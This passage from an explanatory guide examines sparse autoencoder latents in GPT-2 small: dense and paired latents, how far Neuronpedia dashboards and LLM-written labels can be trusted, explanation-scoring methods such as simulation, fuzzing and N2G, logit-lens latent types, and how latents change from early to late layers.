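The ten densest latents often include opposing pairs, whose decoder directions have a cosine close to −1. The first-position and repetition latents always seem to have such a partner, and the less dense member of each pair always seems uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjecture that the pairs are a failure of optimisation. For example, if the first-position latent wrongly fires at strength 2 in the middle of a sentence, and its opposite also fires at strength 2, their contributions cancel. The reconstruction is then correct, but the pair takes up two of the k latents allowed to fire.

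### When a whole dictionary becomes dense

A few dense latents are normal at k = 32. But when k is close to the stream's 768 dimensions, the dictionary can reconstruct the vectors well by learning the directions along which they vary most and using those directions on nearly every token. This is close to principal component analysis and doesn't require sparse features.

Gao and colleagues detected dense solutions by averaging the firing frequencies of the 768 densest latents. For a dictionary with k = 512, this average would be 67% (512/768) if the same 512 latents always fired, and 1.6% if firings were spread evenly over 32,768 latents. On GPT-2 small, dense solutions began to appear around k = 256 and were clear at k = 512. At that point, adding latents reduced the reconstruction error much less than at smaller k, the latents were noticeably harder to interpret, and removing a single latent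 no longer had a narrowly focused effect on the model's predictions. If the released dictionaries use k = 32, they are well below this range.

### Artefacts or real signals?

Bloom treats dense latents mostly as a fault. They greatly improve reconstruction but generally seem uninterpretable, and he noticed that resampling, or a better starting value for the decoder bias, helped remove them. But he also asks how anyone would know if some of the model's features really were dense.

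Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue in a 2025 Google DeepMind update that average interpretability scores can hide the problem, because researchers usually sample all latents with equal probability. Under the Zipf estimate, latents that fire on more than one token in ten make up 0.1% of a dictionary of 32,768 but produce about 20% of its firings. A random sample of 400 latents, the number Gao and colleagues scored in each dictionary, would include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

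Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, tried to train away high-frequency latents by changing the sparsity penalty. A reader objected that these latents might be the axes of a subspace the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. For example, a dictionary could represent position with two latents that vary in strength, or with twenty that each cover a short stretch of text. The twenty would be sparser and easier to describe, but they would split up a single quantity.

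In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied the positional latents in a dictionary that Bloom trained at layer 0. Position is certainly a real signal there, because every vector includes a position embedding. Nothing similar guarantees that the repetition latent at layer 8 reflects a real signal.

The most thorough defence of dense latents comes from Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, but most of it concerns Gemma 2 2B. Their main test for training artefacts used layer 25, the last layer of that model:

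1. Train a top-k dictionary and find the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.
2. Remove from the model's activations the whole subspace that these latents span.
3. Train a new dictionary on what remains.
4. As a control, do the same with an equal number of latents that aren't dense.

At both widths Sun and colleagues tried, 16,384 and 32,768, the new dictionary had far fewer dense latents after step 3 than the control, which had many. Longer training didn't reduce the number. Dense latents therefore come from something in the activations. They still may not be meaningful, because a direction in which many unrelated sparse features overlap could produce the same result. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such noisy mixtures. They also found a group of dense latents in Gemma's dictionaries that line up with the decoder bias, as one would expect if some dense latents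 compensate for a poorly placed bias.

To find out what the others do, they looked for several types of signal in the dictionaries that Google released for Gemma 2 2B:

| Type | What it tracks | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Start of text: all layers; the others: mainly before layer 10 |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as against words like "the" | Early layers |
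| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next; some control how confident the prediction is | Final layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Across layers |

The context-binding latents challenge the idea that each latent has one fixed meaning. One opposing pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model along such directions, its continuations often moved towards the matching topic in that text. A language model judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuations with examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the examples came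 from other texts. These figures are for the pairs that responded best to the pushes. All the types together cover less than half of the dense latents.

For GPT-2 small, Sun and colleagues tested only whether dense latents form opposing pairs, using a top-k dictionary they trained on layer 11. They compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine between the two encoder directions by the cosine between the two decoder directions, and took the largest product as the latent's score. Two latents with cosines of −0.95 and −0.98 give a product of 0.93. As in Gemma, the densest latents had the highest scores.

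They explain the pairs differently than Gao and colleagues do. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. If a signal runs from −1 to 1 along some line, one latent can represent the positive values and another, pointing the opposite way, can represent the negative ones. Each may then fire on up to half of all tokens even if nothing went wrong in training.

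Counting how often the two latents in each of Gao and colleagues' layer 8 pairs fire together would be a simple way to test the two explanations. Latents that cancel each other's errors must fire on the same tokens, whereas latents for the two halves of a line should never fire together. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that most latents firing on more than 10% of tokens have an opposite with which they never fire. This favours the signed-line explanation in general, but the layer 8 pairs could still be an exception, especially since one member of each pair looked meaningless.

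The workshop paper also reports that the dense latents span a consistent subspace across dictionaries trained from different random starts, but the individual latents vary. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, kept finding the same four at layer 8, so the position and repetition latents may be unusually stable. For other dense latents, studying the pair or the whole subspace is safer than labeling each latent separately.

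## What does a Neuronpedia dashboard show, and how far can it be trusted?

Anyone who wants to know what a latent responds to will usually start with its dashboard, the page that Neuronpedia gives it. The example here is latent 1681 in Bloom's layer 5 dictionary, which two language models have linked to Star Wars. Its ID, 5-res-jb:1681, combines the layer, the residual stream, Joseph Bloom's initials and the latent's number. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide for users, describes most of the panels:

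| Panel | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Short labels written by language models or users, who can also vote on them |
| Score | For some explanations, a number up to 100 for how well the explanation predicts the latent's activations |
| Top activations | The passages in which the latent fired most strongly |
| Density and histogram | The share of tokens on which the latent fires, and how its activation values are distributed |
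| Positive and negative logits | The tokens that the latent's direction promotes and suppresses most |
| Similar latents and neurons | Latents with similar directions, and neurons with correlated activations |
| Live test | A box for typing in new text to see where the latent fires |

Latent 1681 has a density of 0.026%, so it fires on about one token in 3,800. The average latent at layer 5 fires about seven times as often.

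The feature's most promoted tokens are "Kenobi" (0.95) and "Awakens" (0.94). The rest of the top ten includes "Odyssey", "Adventures", "trilogy", "Rebels" and several tokens with trademark signs. The most suppressed tokens are word fragments such as "onym" (−0.86) and "uckland" (−0.71), which have no obvious connection to films.

These numbers come from the weights alone. Each is the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with the vector that GPT-2 uses for that token in its final prediction. The list shows how the latent would affect the prediction if its direction went straight to the output. At layer 5, seven more blocks run first, and they may use the direction for something else.

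The promoted tokens are also less specific than the label. "Kenobi", "Awakens" and "Rebels" point to Star Wars, but "Odyssey", "Adventures", "trilogy" and the trademark signs could follow the names of many film or game series. The label "names of entertainment franchises" would fit this panel equally well, so a reader has to look at the activating texts to choose between them.

### Where the texts come from

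The dashboard for latent 1681 draws on 24,576 passages from OpenWebText, each 128 tokens long, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. The dictionary also happens to have 24,576 latents, but the two numbers are set separately. Neuronpedia uses the same number of passages for a much wider OpenAI dictionary of attention outputs.

Latent 1681's listed density implies that it fired about 820 times in this sample. A latent that fires on one token in a million would have only about three examples, too few to tell a pattern from a coincidence. The sample size also differs between suites. Neuronpedia used 12,288 passages for a layer 6 dictionary from Apollo Research, half as many as for Bloom's.

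The dashboards show examples from OpenWebText, which Bloom also used to train his dictionaries. The dashboards therefore show little about how a latent behaves on text that is rare in that collection.

### How language models write the labels

Neuronpedia labels these latents with a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. A language model receives passages in which a latent fired, with the activation next to each token, and writes a short description of what the latent responds to. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the first label for latent 1681, "words related to the Star Wars franchise", and GPT-4o mini later added a similar one. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), which compares explanation methods on Gemma dictionaries, GPT-4o mini writes Neuronpedia's default labels, and the site also offers labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

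Different models can give the same latent labels of different breadth. On Neuronpedia, latent 14057 at layer 0 has three:

| Model | Label, in brief |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Star Wars characters or terms |
| GPT-4o mini | The Jedi and Sith |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Jedi", particularly in *Return of the Jedi* |

The first label implies that the latent will fire on a passage about Darth Vader's helmet that never mentions the Jedi or the Sith, but the third implies that it won't. Readers can't see this disagreement if a citation gives only one label. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes Bloom's GPT-2 latents in a structured language instead of free English, to try to make the labels more precise. But it takes its activating texts from Neuronpedia, so the new labels depend on the same sample.

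A label may also fit more than one latent. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label for latent 23, in the same layer 5 dictionary as latent 1681, also refers to Star Wars, so "the Star Wars latent at layer 5" is ambiguous without an index.

It isn't clear how many latents have labels. Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, began by generating activation data for the first 3,000 or so latents in each of Bloom's twelve dictionaries. In March 2024, Lin and Bloom said in *Announcing Neuronpedia* that they had automatically interpreted Bloom's residual stream latents, but they didn't give a number. The total can't be much above 277,000, because the other 17,900 or so latents are dead and have no activating text to explain.

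### How language models score them

The method by Bills and colleagues also includes a score, based on simulation:

1. A language model reads the explanation and a passage, but not the real activations.
2. It predicts the latent's activation on each token.
3. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. The top score on Neuronpedia is 100. In a comment on Bloom's post, Lin reported a GPT-4 score of 96 for latent 1681. He was showing readers how to submit their own explanations, so the score apparently belongs to one he wrote, not to either of the machine-written labels.

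Before 2024, Neuronpedia was a game that collected more than 10,000 explanations from players, and half of those explanations scored higher on this measure than GPT-4's.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a value for every token. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, proposed two classification tasks that take less compute, which *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* also uses. In detection, a model is given the explanation and identifies which of several passages contain a token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Fuzzing is a stricter test of whether the explanation identifies the right tokens. Given only the explanation that a latent is related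 to Star Wars, a model could pick the right passage in detection but be unable to tell whether the latent activates on "Star", on "Wars" or on the word after them.

EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with its method would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the same rates, explaining all 294,912 of Bloom's latents would cost roughly $260 with Llama 3.1, $1,700 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or $39,000 with earlier methods. EleutherAI also found that the open models wrote somewhat worse explanations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At these lower costs, explaining every latent is now less of a problem than determining whether a high-scoring explanation is right.

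### Why the strongest examples mislead

Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that predicts firing on every "stop" is clearly too broad, but it gets a high score from the simulation method. To see why, it helps to separate two measures:

precision = correct predictions of firing / all predictions of firing

recall = correct predictions of firing / all actual firings

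Suppose that the latent always fires at the same strength. The table shows how the explanation "the word stop" would do on two invented samples:

| Sample | "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | Other uses of "stop" | Other tokens | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages chosen because the latent fires | 20 | 0 | 980 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary text | 20 | 80 | 99,900 | 20% | 100% | 0.45 |

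The first sample has no counterexamples, so the explanation looks perfect. Adding a little random text wouldn't help much, because the word "stop" is rare. Gao and colleagues say that simulation scores depend disproportionately on recall, and that the problem gets worse as dictionaries get wider and their latents become more specific. Measuring precision properly requires simulating enough text to find the places where an explanation wrongly predicts firing, and doing that with GPT-4 would be extremely expensive.

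*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests metrics for scoring explanations by changing a correct explanation's predictions in two ways: adding wrong labels or removing right ones. A good metric should fall in both cases. On the final layer of GPT-2 small, adding labels lowered precision in 100% of cases but never lowered recall, because predicting more firings can't make an explanation miss more of them. Removing labels lowered recall in 98% of cases but precision in only 47%, so neither metric is enough on its own.

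Top examples can also make a latent look more specific than it is. Bloom warned that they can be very misleading and suggested that people look for cases related to Berkson's paradox, in which selecting the data creates a pattern that isn't there in general. Suppose a latent's activation is 1 for science fiction, 1 for film titles, and 2 for both. If enough passages have both, they will fill the top of the list, and a reader will conclude that the latent requires both, even though either is enough to activate it.

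The top examples for OpenAI's first-position latent at layer 8 would leave out the roughly 95% of its firings that occur at other positions.

### OpenAI's n-gram test

To measure precision cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced English explanations with patterns of tokens that a computer can search for. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that Foote and colleagues published in 2023. It works as follows:

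1. Take up to 16 random examples on which the latent fires.
2. In each, find the shortest run of tokens, ending at the active one, that still gives at least half of the original activation.
3. Replace each token in that run with a padding token. If the latent still fires, allow any token in that place.
4. Add a padding token at the start to check whether the latent depends on its absolute position in the text.
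5. Combine the patterns, and measure recall on up to 16 other firings.

For the "don't stop" latent, this could produce the patterns "don't stop" and "can't stop", which wouldn't match "bus stop". The examples in step 1 come from all activation strengths, so the test includes weak activations that a list of top examples would leave out.

In one successful case, the latent seems to respond to words for pranks and puns. Its patterns have a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so their matches are nearly always right, but they miss 44% of the firings. In an unsuccessful case, the latent fires inside strings of digits such as dates and timestamps, and its patterns have a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. N2G can only express simple rules, so a high score is good evidence that a latent is simple. A latent with a low score, like this one, may still follow a more complex rule.

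At the same width and a similar L0, top-k dictionaries had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU dictionaries and more than 0.9 times their precision. If a ReLU dictionary had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.30, a top-k dictionary at exactly those ratios would score 0.45 on both. Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), would be 0.45, compared with 0.375 for the ReLU dictionary.

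Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that top-k latents have fewer spurious activations. A ReLU latent can fire weakly on many tokens unrelated to its main pattern, and each such firing lowers recall. The top-k rule sets most of these firings to zero. It may also suppress a few genuine ones, which would explain the small loss of precision.

N2G worked best on dictionaries with more latents and a smaller k. The exception was a dictionary with 2,048 latents and k = 512, in which many latents fire so often that predicting that they always fire is nearly correct. This is a weakness of precision and recall, which measure only whether a latent fires, not how strongly.

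Gao and colleagues therefore also used the patterns to predict activation strengths, decoded the predictions into a residual stream vector at layer 8, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on that vector. The patterns accounted for more of the model's performance than explanations based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, and again did better with wider and sparser dictionaries. This test is much stricter than scoring a label, because the predictions have to be good enough for the model to use.

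### Do weak activations match the label?

Weak activations are the most common reason to doubt a label that fits the top examples. One commenter on Bloom's post reported that the latents that activate most weakly on a token usually don't make sense for the text. The commenter proposed removing them from the reconstruction and measuring GPT-2's loss again. If the loss improved, the weak activations would probably be noise, but if it got worse, they would contain something that the model uses and people can't yet interpret. Bloom tentatively guessed that weak activations matter in particular cases where nuance is important.

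Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found many latents whose random activations had an easily recognisable pattern, but this was an informal impression. They also acknowledge that a large fraction of random activations, especially in the GPT-4 dictionaries, don't yet fit a single meaning well enough.

A fair test has to sample the whole range of activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for several models, including GPT-2. It divides each latent's nonzero activations into quartiles and shows the explaining model up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile. A different model then tests the explanation on separate articles, using up to 50 active examples from across the quartiles and 50 random inactive ones. Using separate models to write and test explanations also makes it harder for a model to score well through its own habits of phrasing.

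The same paper includes a harder set of inactive examples, chosen because a latent with a similar decoder direction fires on them. For latent 1681, random inactive passages would mostly have nothing to do with films, so even "science fiction" would seem like an adequate explanation. Passages that activate another Star Wars latent but not this one would test whether the label describes what is specific to latent 1681.

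### What a good score can hide

The test data can also contain clues to the answers. In a fuzzing test, for instance, the marked tokens might tend to be in different places in the correct and incorrect examples. A model could then do well without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) looks for structural shortcuts in this kind of data, including Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for 500 random latents in Bloom's layer 8 dictionary.

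Each of those runs has only 25 snippets, so individual scores are imprecise even without shortcuts. If a model would be right on 80% of snippets in the long run, its accuracy on 25 has a standard error of 8 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08). Two labels with fuzzing accuracies of 76% and 84% could easily be equally good.

More fundamentally, a latent's high score may not show that it reflects anything the model learned. A commenter on *Announcing Neuronpedia* worried that SAEs might reveal the structure of the data instead of the network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first published in 2025, tests this with SAEs for trained and random Pythia models. The two sets of SAEs often had similar reconstruction metrics. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents and was then given a fuzzing test. The results were measured by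 AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the results for trained and random weights overlapped. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding as a control, the scores fell close to chance. This suggests that random transformers do so well because a token normally enters as the same vector each time, and the random blocks leave that vector recognisable. A dictionary can therefore have a latent for "Kenobi", and a language model can label it correctly, although the network has learned nothing about Star Wars.

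The result doesn't mean that latents from trained models are equally trivial. The researchers also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is divided equally among four has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, as it should if later latents are more abstract, but in models with random weights it generally stayed lower and didn't rise in this way.

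The study didn't test GPT-2. Random weights gave relatively low scores in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. GPT-2 small has only 124 million, so the gap between trained and random weights might be easier to see there. Even so, the study shows that a good average score doesn't prove a dictionary has found learned features. A latent that always fires on the same word is especially weak evidence, since random weights can produce one too.

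### Grouping latents by context

Dashboards present latents one at a time, mostly as lists of tokens and passages. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) tried comparing latents by how the tokens around their activations are connected. They selected 2,048 latents from Bloom's layer 6 dictionary and ran GPT-2 on about 79,000 tokens of synthetic text, including code, web addresses, emails and passages in several languages.

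For each latent, they drew a graph of the 30 tokens that occurred most often near its stronger activations, and linked two tokens if they appeared together at least three times. They then compared the graphs only by their patterns of connections, so two latents could be similar even if they had no tokens in common. Finally, they sorted the latents into ten groups.

To judge the groups, they classified each latent by whether its tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture. A group's purity is the share of its latents in its most common class. Alphabetic purity is the average purity of the groups in which letters are the most common class, or 0 if there are no such groups.

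| Latents grouped by | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity |
|---|---|---|
| Context graph | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder direction | 0.754 | 0.000 |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The graphs picked out one mostly alphabetic group, which decoder directions didn't, and removing the links between tokens made this group disappear. But simple token counts did better on both measures. The overall purity of 0.760 is only slightly higher than the 0.754 that would result from putting all 2,048 selected latents into a single group, since the figures imply that about 75.4% of them are in the symbol class.

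Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token lists, but the evidence for even this is limited. Symbols dominated nine of the ten groups, which may reflect the code and web addresses in the synthetic text as much as layer 6 itself. They also kept only latents that fired on at least 0.1% of tokens, which would exclude a latent as rare as the Star Wars one is on web text. For now, the graphs may help people find latents that fire in similar contexts, but they don't make any individual label more reliable.

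### Before citing a dashboard

A careful reader who wanted to cite latent 1681 as a Star Wars latent would first do the following:

- **Identify the source.** Give the full ID and quote the label together with the model that wrote it. If there is a score, open its details and check which explanation it belongs to and how many examples it used.
- **Look below the top examples.** Read some from the middle and bottom of the activation range, and check whether the latent fires on many different words or just one.
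- **Try near misses.** In the live test, compare "Star Wars" with "Star Trek", "trade wars" and "the Hobbit trilogy", and try a passage about Obi-Wan that never names the series. Lin and Bloom added this tool because the strongest examples can mislead. Texts should stay within 128 tokens, the limit for Bloom's dictionaries.
- **Look for competitors.** Neuronpedia can search a layer's explanations and list the latents that fire on a given text. If latent 23 fires on the same passages, the claim should cover both.
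- **Match the claim to the evidence.** A dashboard can support a statement about when the latent fires on web text. Saying that GPT-2 uses the latent to predict the next word requires an intervention, such as switching the latent off and measuring what changes.

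## How do the latents change from early to late layers?

Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives a few example latents from different depths. At layer 2, one fires on a "c" that the tokenizer has split off from the start of a word, and another promotes the first names of presidents. At layer 5, one fires on short stretches of text that involve thanks or apologies. At layer 10, one responds to violence and conflict. These examples seem to progress from pieces of words to themes, as researchers would expect. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) credits a 2021 study with first showing that shallow layers capture low-level features and deeper layers capture high-level patterns.

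But Bloom called his examples anecdotal, and a similar progression is easy to find just by reading labels. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label for latent 6168 at layer 1 is about distributing something. Neuronpedia's label for latent 58 at layer 3 is about distribution and contribution, and its label for latent 4199 at layer 6 is about things evenly or randomly distributed between groups. The labels alone don't show that the three latents are related, even though they look like a word turning into a concept. For that we need measurements that work at every layer, or a way to match latents between layers.

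### The logit lens

Neuronpedia's lists of promoted and suppressed tokens come from a method called the logit lens. It ignores the remaining blocks and multiplies a latent's decoder direction d by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token:

w = W_U d

Each entry of w measures how much the latent raises or lowers one token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The lists show only the tokens with the highest and lowest entries.

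Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, studied the whole distribution of w for the latents at layer 8. Most distributions look roughly normal, with a few outliers that often form a recognisable group. The highest tokens for latent 6649, for instance, have to do with statistics. To find less typical latents, they computed the standard deviation σ of each distribution and two measures of its shape, where μ is the mean:

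skewness = average of ((w − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((w − μ)/σ)⁴

A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Bloom and Lin describe four types of latent. In the table's idealised examples, each latent gives one weight to every token in a set and another weight to all other tokens.

| Type | What the latent does | Idealised example | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
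| Partition | Raises a large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | Raises the 17,122 tokens without an initial space | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Suppression | Mainly lowers a large set | Lowers the same 17,122 tokens | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| Prediction | Raises a recognisable class | Raises the 1,691 tokens made of digits | 5.2 | 28 |
| Local context | Raises a few specific tokens | Raises 50 tokens that close a bracket | 32 | 1,000 |

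Latent 4467 is a partition latent that promotes tokens without a leading space, although this isn't obvious from its dashboard. Bloom and Lin weren't sure whether suppression latents are a separate type or partition latents that work in narrower contexts.

A test borrowed from biology helps identify which class of tokens a latent promotes. It ranks all tokens by w and checks whether the members of a chosen set cluster near one end. Latent 89's dashboard suggested that it promotes tokens of two capital letters, but the test showed that it promotes all-capital tokens in general. Latent 5382 promotes verbs ending in "-ing". Some apparent exceptions, such as "Viking" and "String", were mistakes by the software that sorted the tokens into parts of speech.

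The test can only find sets that someone has thought of in advance, and a high score can be misleading. Latent 2896 scored highly for boys' names, but it often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". It promotes titles such as "Mr" as well as male names, and suppresses words associated with women.

Bloom and Lin published box plots of skewness and kurtosis for every layer, but they explored only layer 8 in detail, and even there they didn't count the latents of each type. It is therefore unknown how the four types are spread across GPT-2's layers.

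### Recognising a token or predicting it

The logit lens is harder to interpret in early layers because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. A latent that only records that the current token is "c" will have a direction similar to the embedding of "c". The lens will then list "c" among the latent's promoted tokens, even if the latent doesn't make another "c" more likely.

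Latent 18206 at layer 8 has this ambiguity. It both promotes girls' names and fires on them. It fires on "Carol" and on the "ole" of "Carole", but not on "ole" by itself. Bloom and Lin couldn't tell exactly what it was doing because of the shared matrix.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, test a latent's input and output sides separately. They multiply its encoder vector by the token embeddings to see which inputs should activate it, and its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to see which outputs it promotes. A latent passes on either side if the highest-scoring tokens for that side resemble one another in spelling and embedding and the scores are concentrated on few tokens.

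In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices for input and output, the share of latents that pass on the input side is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. On the output side, the share starts near zero and exceeds 50% at the last layer. In the Gemma 2 models, which use one matrix for both, as GPT-2 does, the share on each side is high at the start, lower in the middle and high again at the end. The exact percentages depend on the cutoffs, but this U-shape persisted when Liu and Deng varied them.

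They didn't test GPT-2, but its shared embedding and unembedding matrix suggests that it would look more like Gemma. Clear lists of promoted tokens at layers 0 to 2 would then mostly show which tokens activate the latents. If the President latent at layer 2 fires on the word "President", the names it promotes are a prediction, since they differ from the current token. If it fires on the names themselves, the lens may only be listing the tokens that activate it.

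In the middle layers, a latent may have no clear list of tokens because it acts through later blocks instead of directly on the output. *Query Lens*, an ICML 2026 paper, extends the logit lens to include those indirect effects and the inputs that activate a latent. It reports coherent sets of tokens for latents that were previously uninterpretable.

### OpenAI's comparison of layers

Gao and colleagues compared the layers of GPT-2 small using dictionaries with 32,768 latents and k = 32. Explanations based on token patterns (n-grams) predicted the latents of earlier layers more accurately. Later layers did better on the 61 classification tasks, and switching off one of their latents had a more concentrated effect on the output.

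The first two results fit Bloom's examples. At layer 0, only one attention layer has brought in information from other tokens, so many latents can respond to little more than the current token and its neighbours. Sentiment or the topic of a news story depends on a longer passage, and the model needs several attention layers to combine that information. Every dictionary had the same width and k, so the trends can't be due to later dictionaries using more latents per token.

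The result about output effects needs more care. The researchers switch off one latent on one token and record the change in every logit, for that token and later ones, over 16 positions in total. They subtract the median change at each position, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities. The score for the remaining changes δ is

(Σ|δ|)² / (N Σδ²)

where N is the total number of logits. Suppose that there are only four. If the changes are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the score is 16/(4 × 16) = 25%, because one logit in four changes. If they are 2, −2, 2 and −2, it is 64/(4 × 16) = 100%. Random changes from a normal distribution would score about 64% (2/π). At layer 8, latents score between 10% and 14%, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream.

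This comparison at layer 8 is good evidence that latents have narrower effects than coordinates. The trend across layers is weaker evidence, because scores would fall with depth even if the latents were no narrower. After the last block, no attention layers remain to carry a change to later tokens. Switching off a latent there can affect only one of the 16 positions, so its score can't exceed 6.25%, however broadly it changes that one prediction. Latents a few blocks earlier also have fewer attention layers left to carry their effects to later tokens than latents at the start.

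Latents can also differ within a single layer, with some tied to a few tokens and others firing on many. In a dictionary that Gao and colleagues examined, the latents fell into two loosely separated groups. About 25% of them lay mostly in a subspace with about 25% of the dimensions, and each of these was active on the equivalent of fewer than 100 vocabulary tokens. Some latents in the other group were active on up to 1,000.

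### Matching latents in neighbouring layers

None of these measurements tracks individual latents from one layer to the next. Bloom had suggested that others look for redundant latents in nearby layers, and in October 2024 Balcells, Lerner and colleagues did this with his dictionaries in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 in passages of 128 tokens and compared every latent with every latent in the next layer, about 6.6 billion pairs.

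They measured similarity in four ways. In the table's hypothetical example, the earlier latent fires on 200 tokens, the later one on 100, and both on 90.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | Tokens on which both fire / tokens on which at least one fires | 90/210 = 0.43 |
| Sufficiency | Tokens on which both fire / tokens on which the earlier one fires | 90/200 = 0.45 |
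| Necessity | Tokens on which both fire / tokens on which the later one fires | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two activations rise and fall together | Depends on their strengths |

For the first three, a latent counts as firing only if it reaches 20% of its maximum activation.

Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passing through to the next layer if its correlation with a latent there is at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by reading the labels of random pairs and judging whether the two meant the same thing. A lower threshold would accept pairs that are related but different, such as a layer 8 latent for long number sequences and a layer 9 latent for phone numbers, which have a correlation of 0.82.

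By this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and in the later layers the share rises to 80%. The rest can form long chains. In this one, the word "panic" is recognisable from layer 0 to layer 5:

| Latent | GPT-3.5 label, in brief | Correlation with the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0/21891 | Panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1/19235 | Intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2/20272 | The word "panic" | 0.99 |
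| 3/18762 | Fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4/17895 | Urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5/21017 | The concept of panic | 0.96 |

The labels change far more than the activations do. The correlations suggest that the latents at layers 2 and 4 fire on nearly the same tokens, although someone comparing only their labels might conclude that GPT-2 had turned a word into the idea of a crisis. The same caution applies to the "distribution" latents at layers 1, 3 and 6. Matching can also reveal bad labels. GPT-3.5 described latent 60 at layer 0 as about padding or cushioning, but after comparing it with its match in layer 1, the researchers found that it responds to the words "pad" and "pads".

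### Do unmatched latents disappear from the model?

Every block adds to the residual stream, so a direction written at one layer stays there unless a later block cancels it. Yet many latents have no match in the next layer. Balcells and colleagues tested whether the information is still in the stream but the next dictionary fails to reconstruct it, by measuring how much of that dictionary's reconstruction error lay along the unmatched latent's decoder direction. They found no sign of the missing latents in the error, and suggested that they no longer exist downstream, possibly because they had split or merged with others.

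The test is evidence against the next dictionary having simply omitted the latent's direction, but it can't show that GPT-2 has discarded the information. If the next dictionary rebuilds the same direction from three other latents, the original latent has no match and the error along its direction is still small. A latent can therefore "disappear" from one dictionary to the next while the model keeps what it represented.

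### Combined and specialised latents

Some unmatched latents seem to combine earlier ones. At layer 1, one latent responds to sheep and another to the word "Lamb", and both are almost always active when a "lamb" latent fires at layer 2. Balcells and colleagues compare such cases to AND gates. In their OR-like cases, the later latent almost always fires when either of two earlier ones does. For example, two layer 0 latents for names containing "Life" both lead to a more general "Life" latent at layer 1. In these examples, the necessity or sufficiency is at least 0.999.

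These scores don't establish the full logical relationship. Suppose two earlier latents fire together on 300 tokens, and a later latent fires on only 100 of those tokens. Both necessity scores are 1, but an AND gate would fire on all 300. Similarly, high sufficiency doesn't rule out other causes for the later latent.

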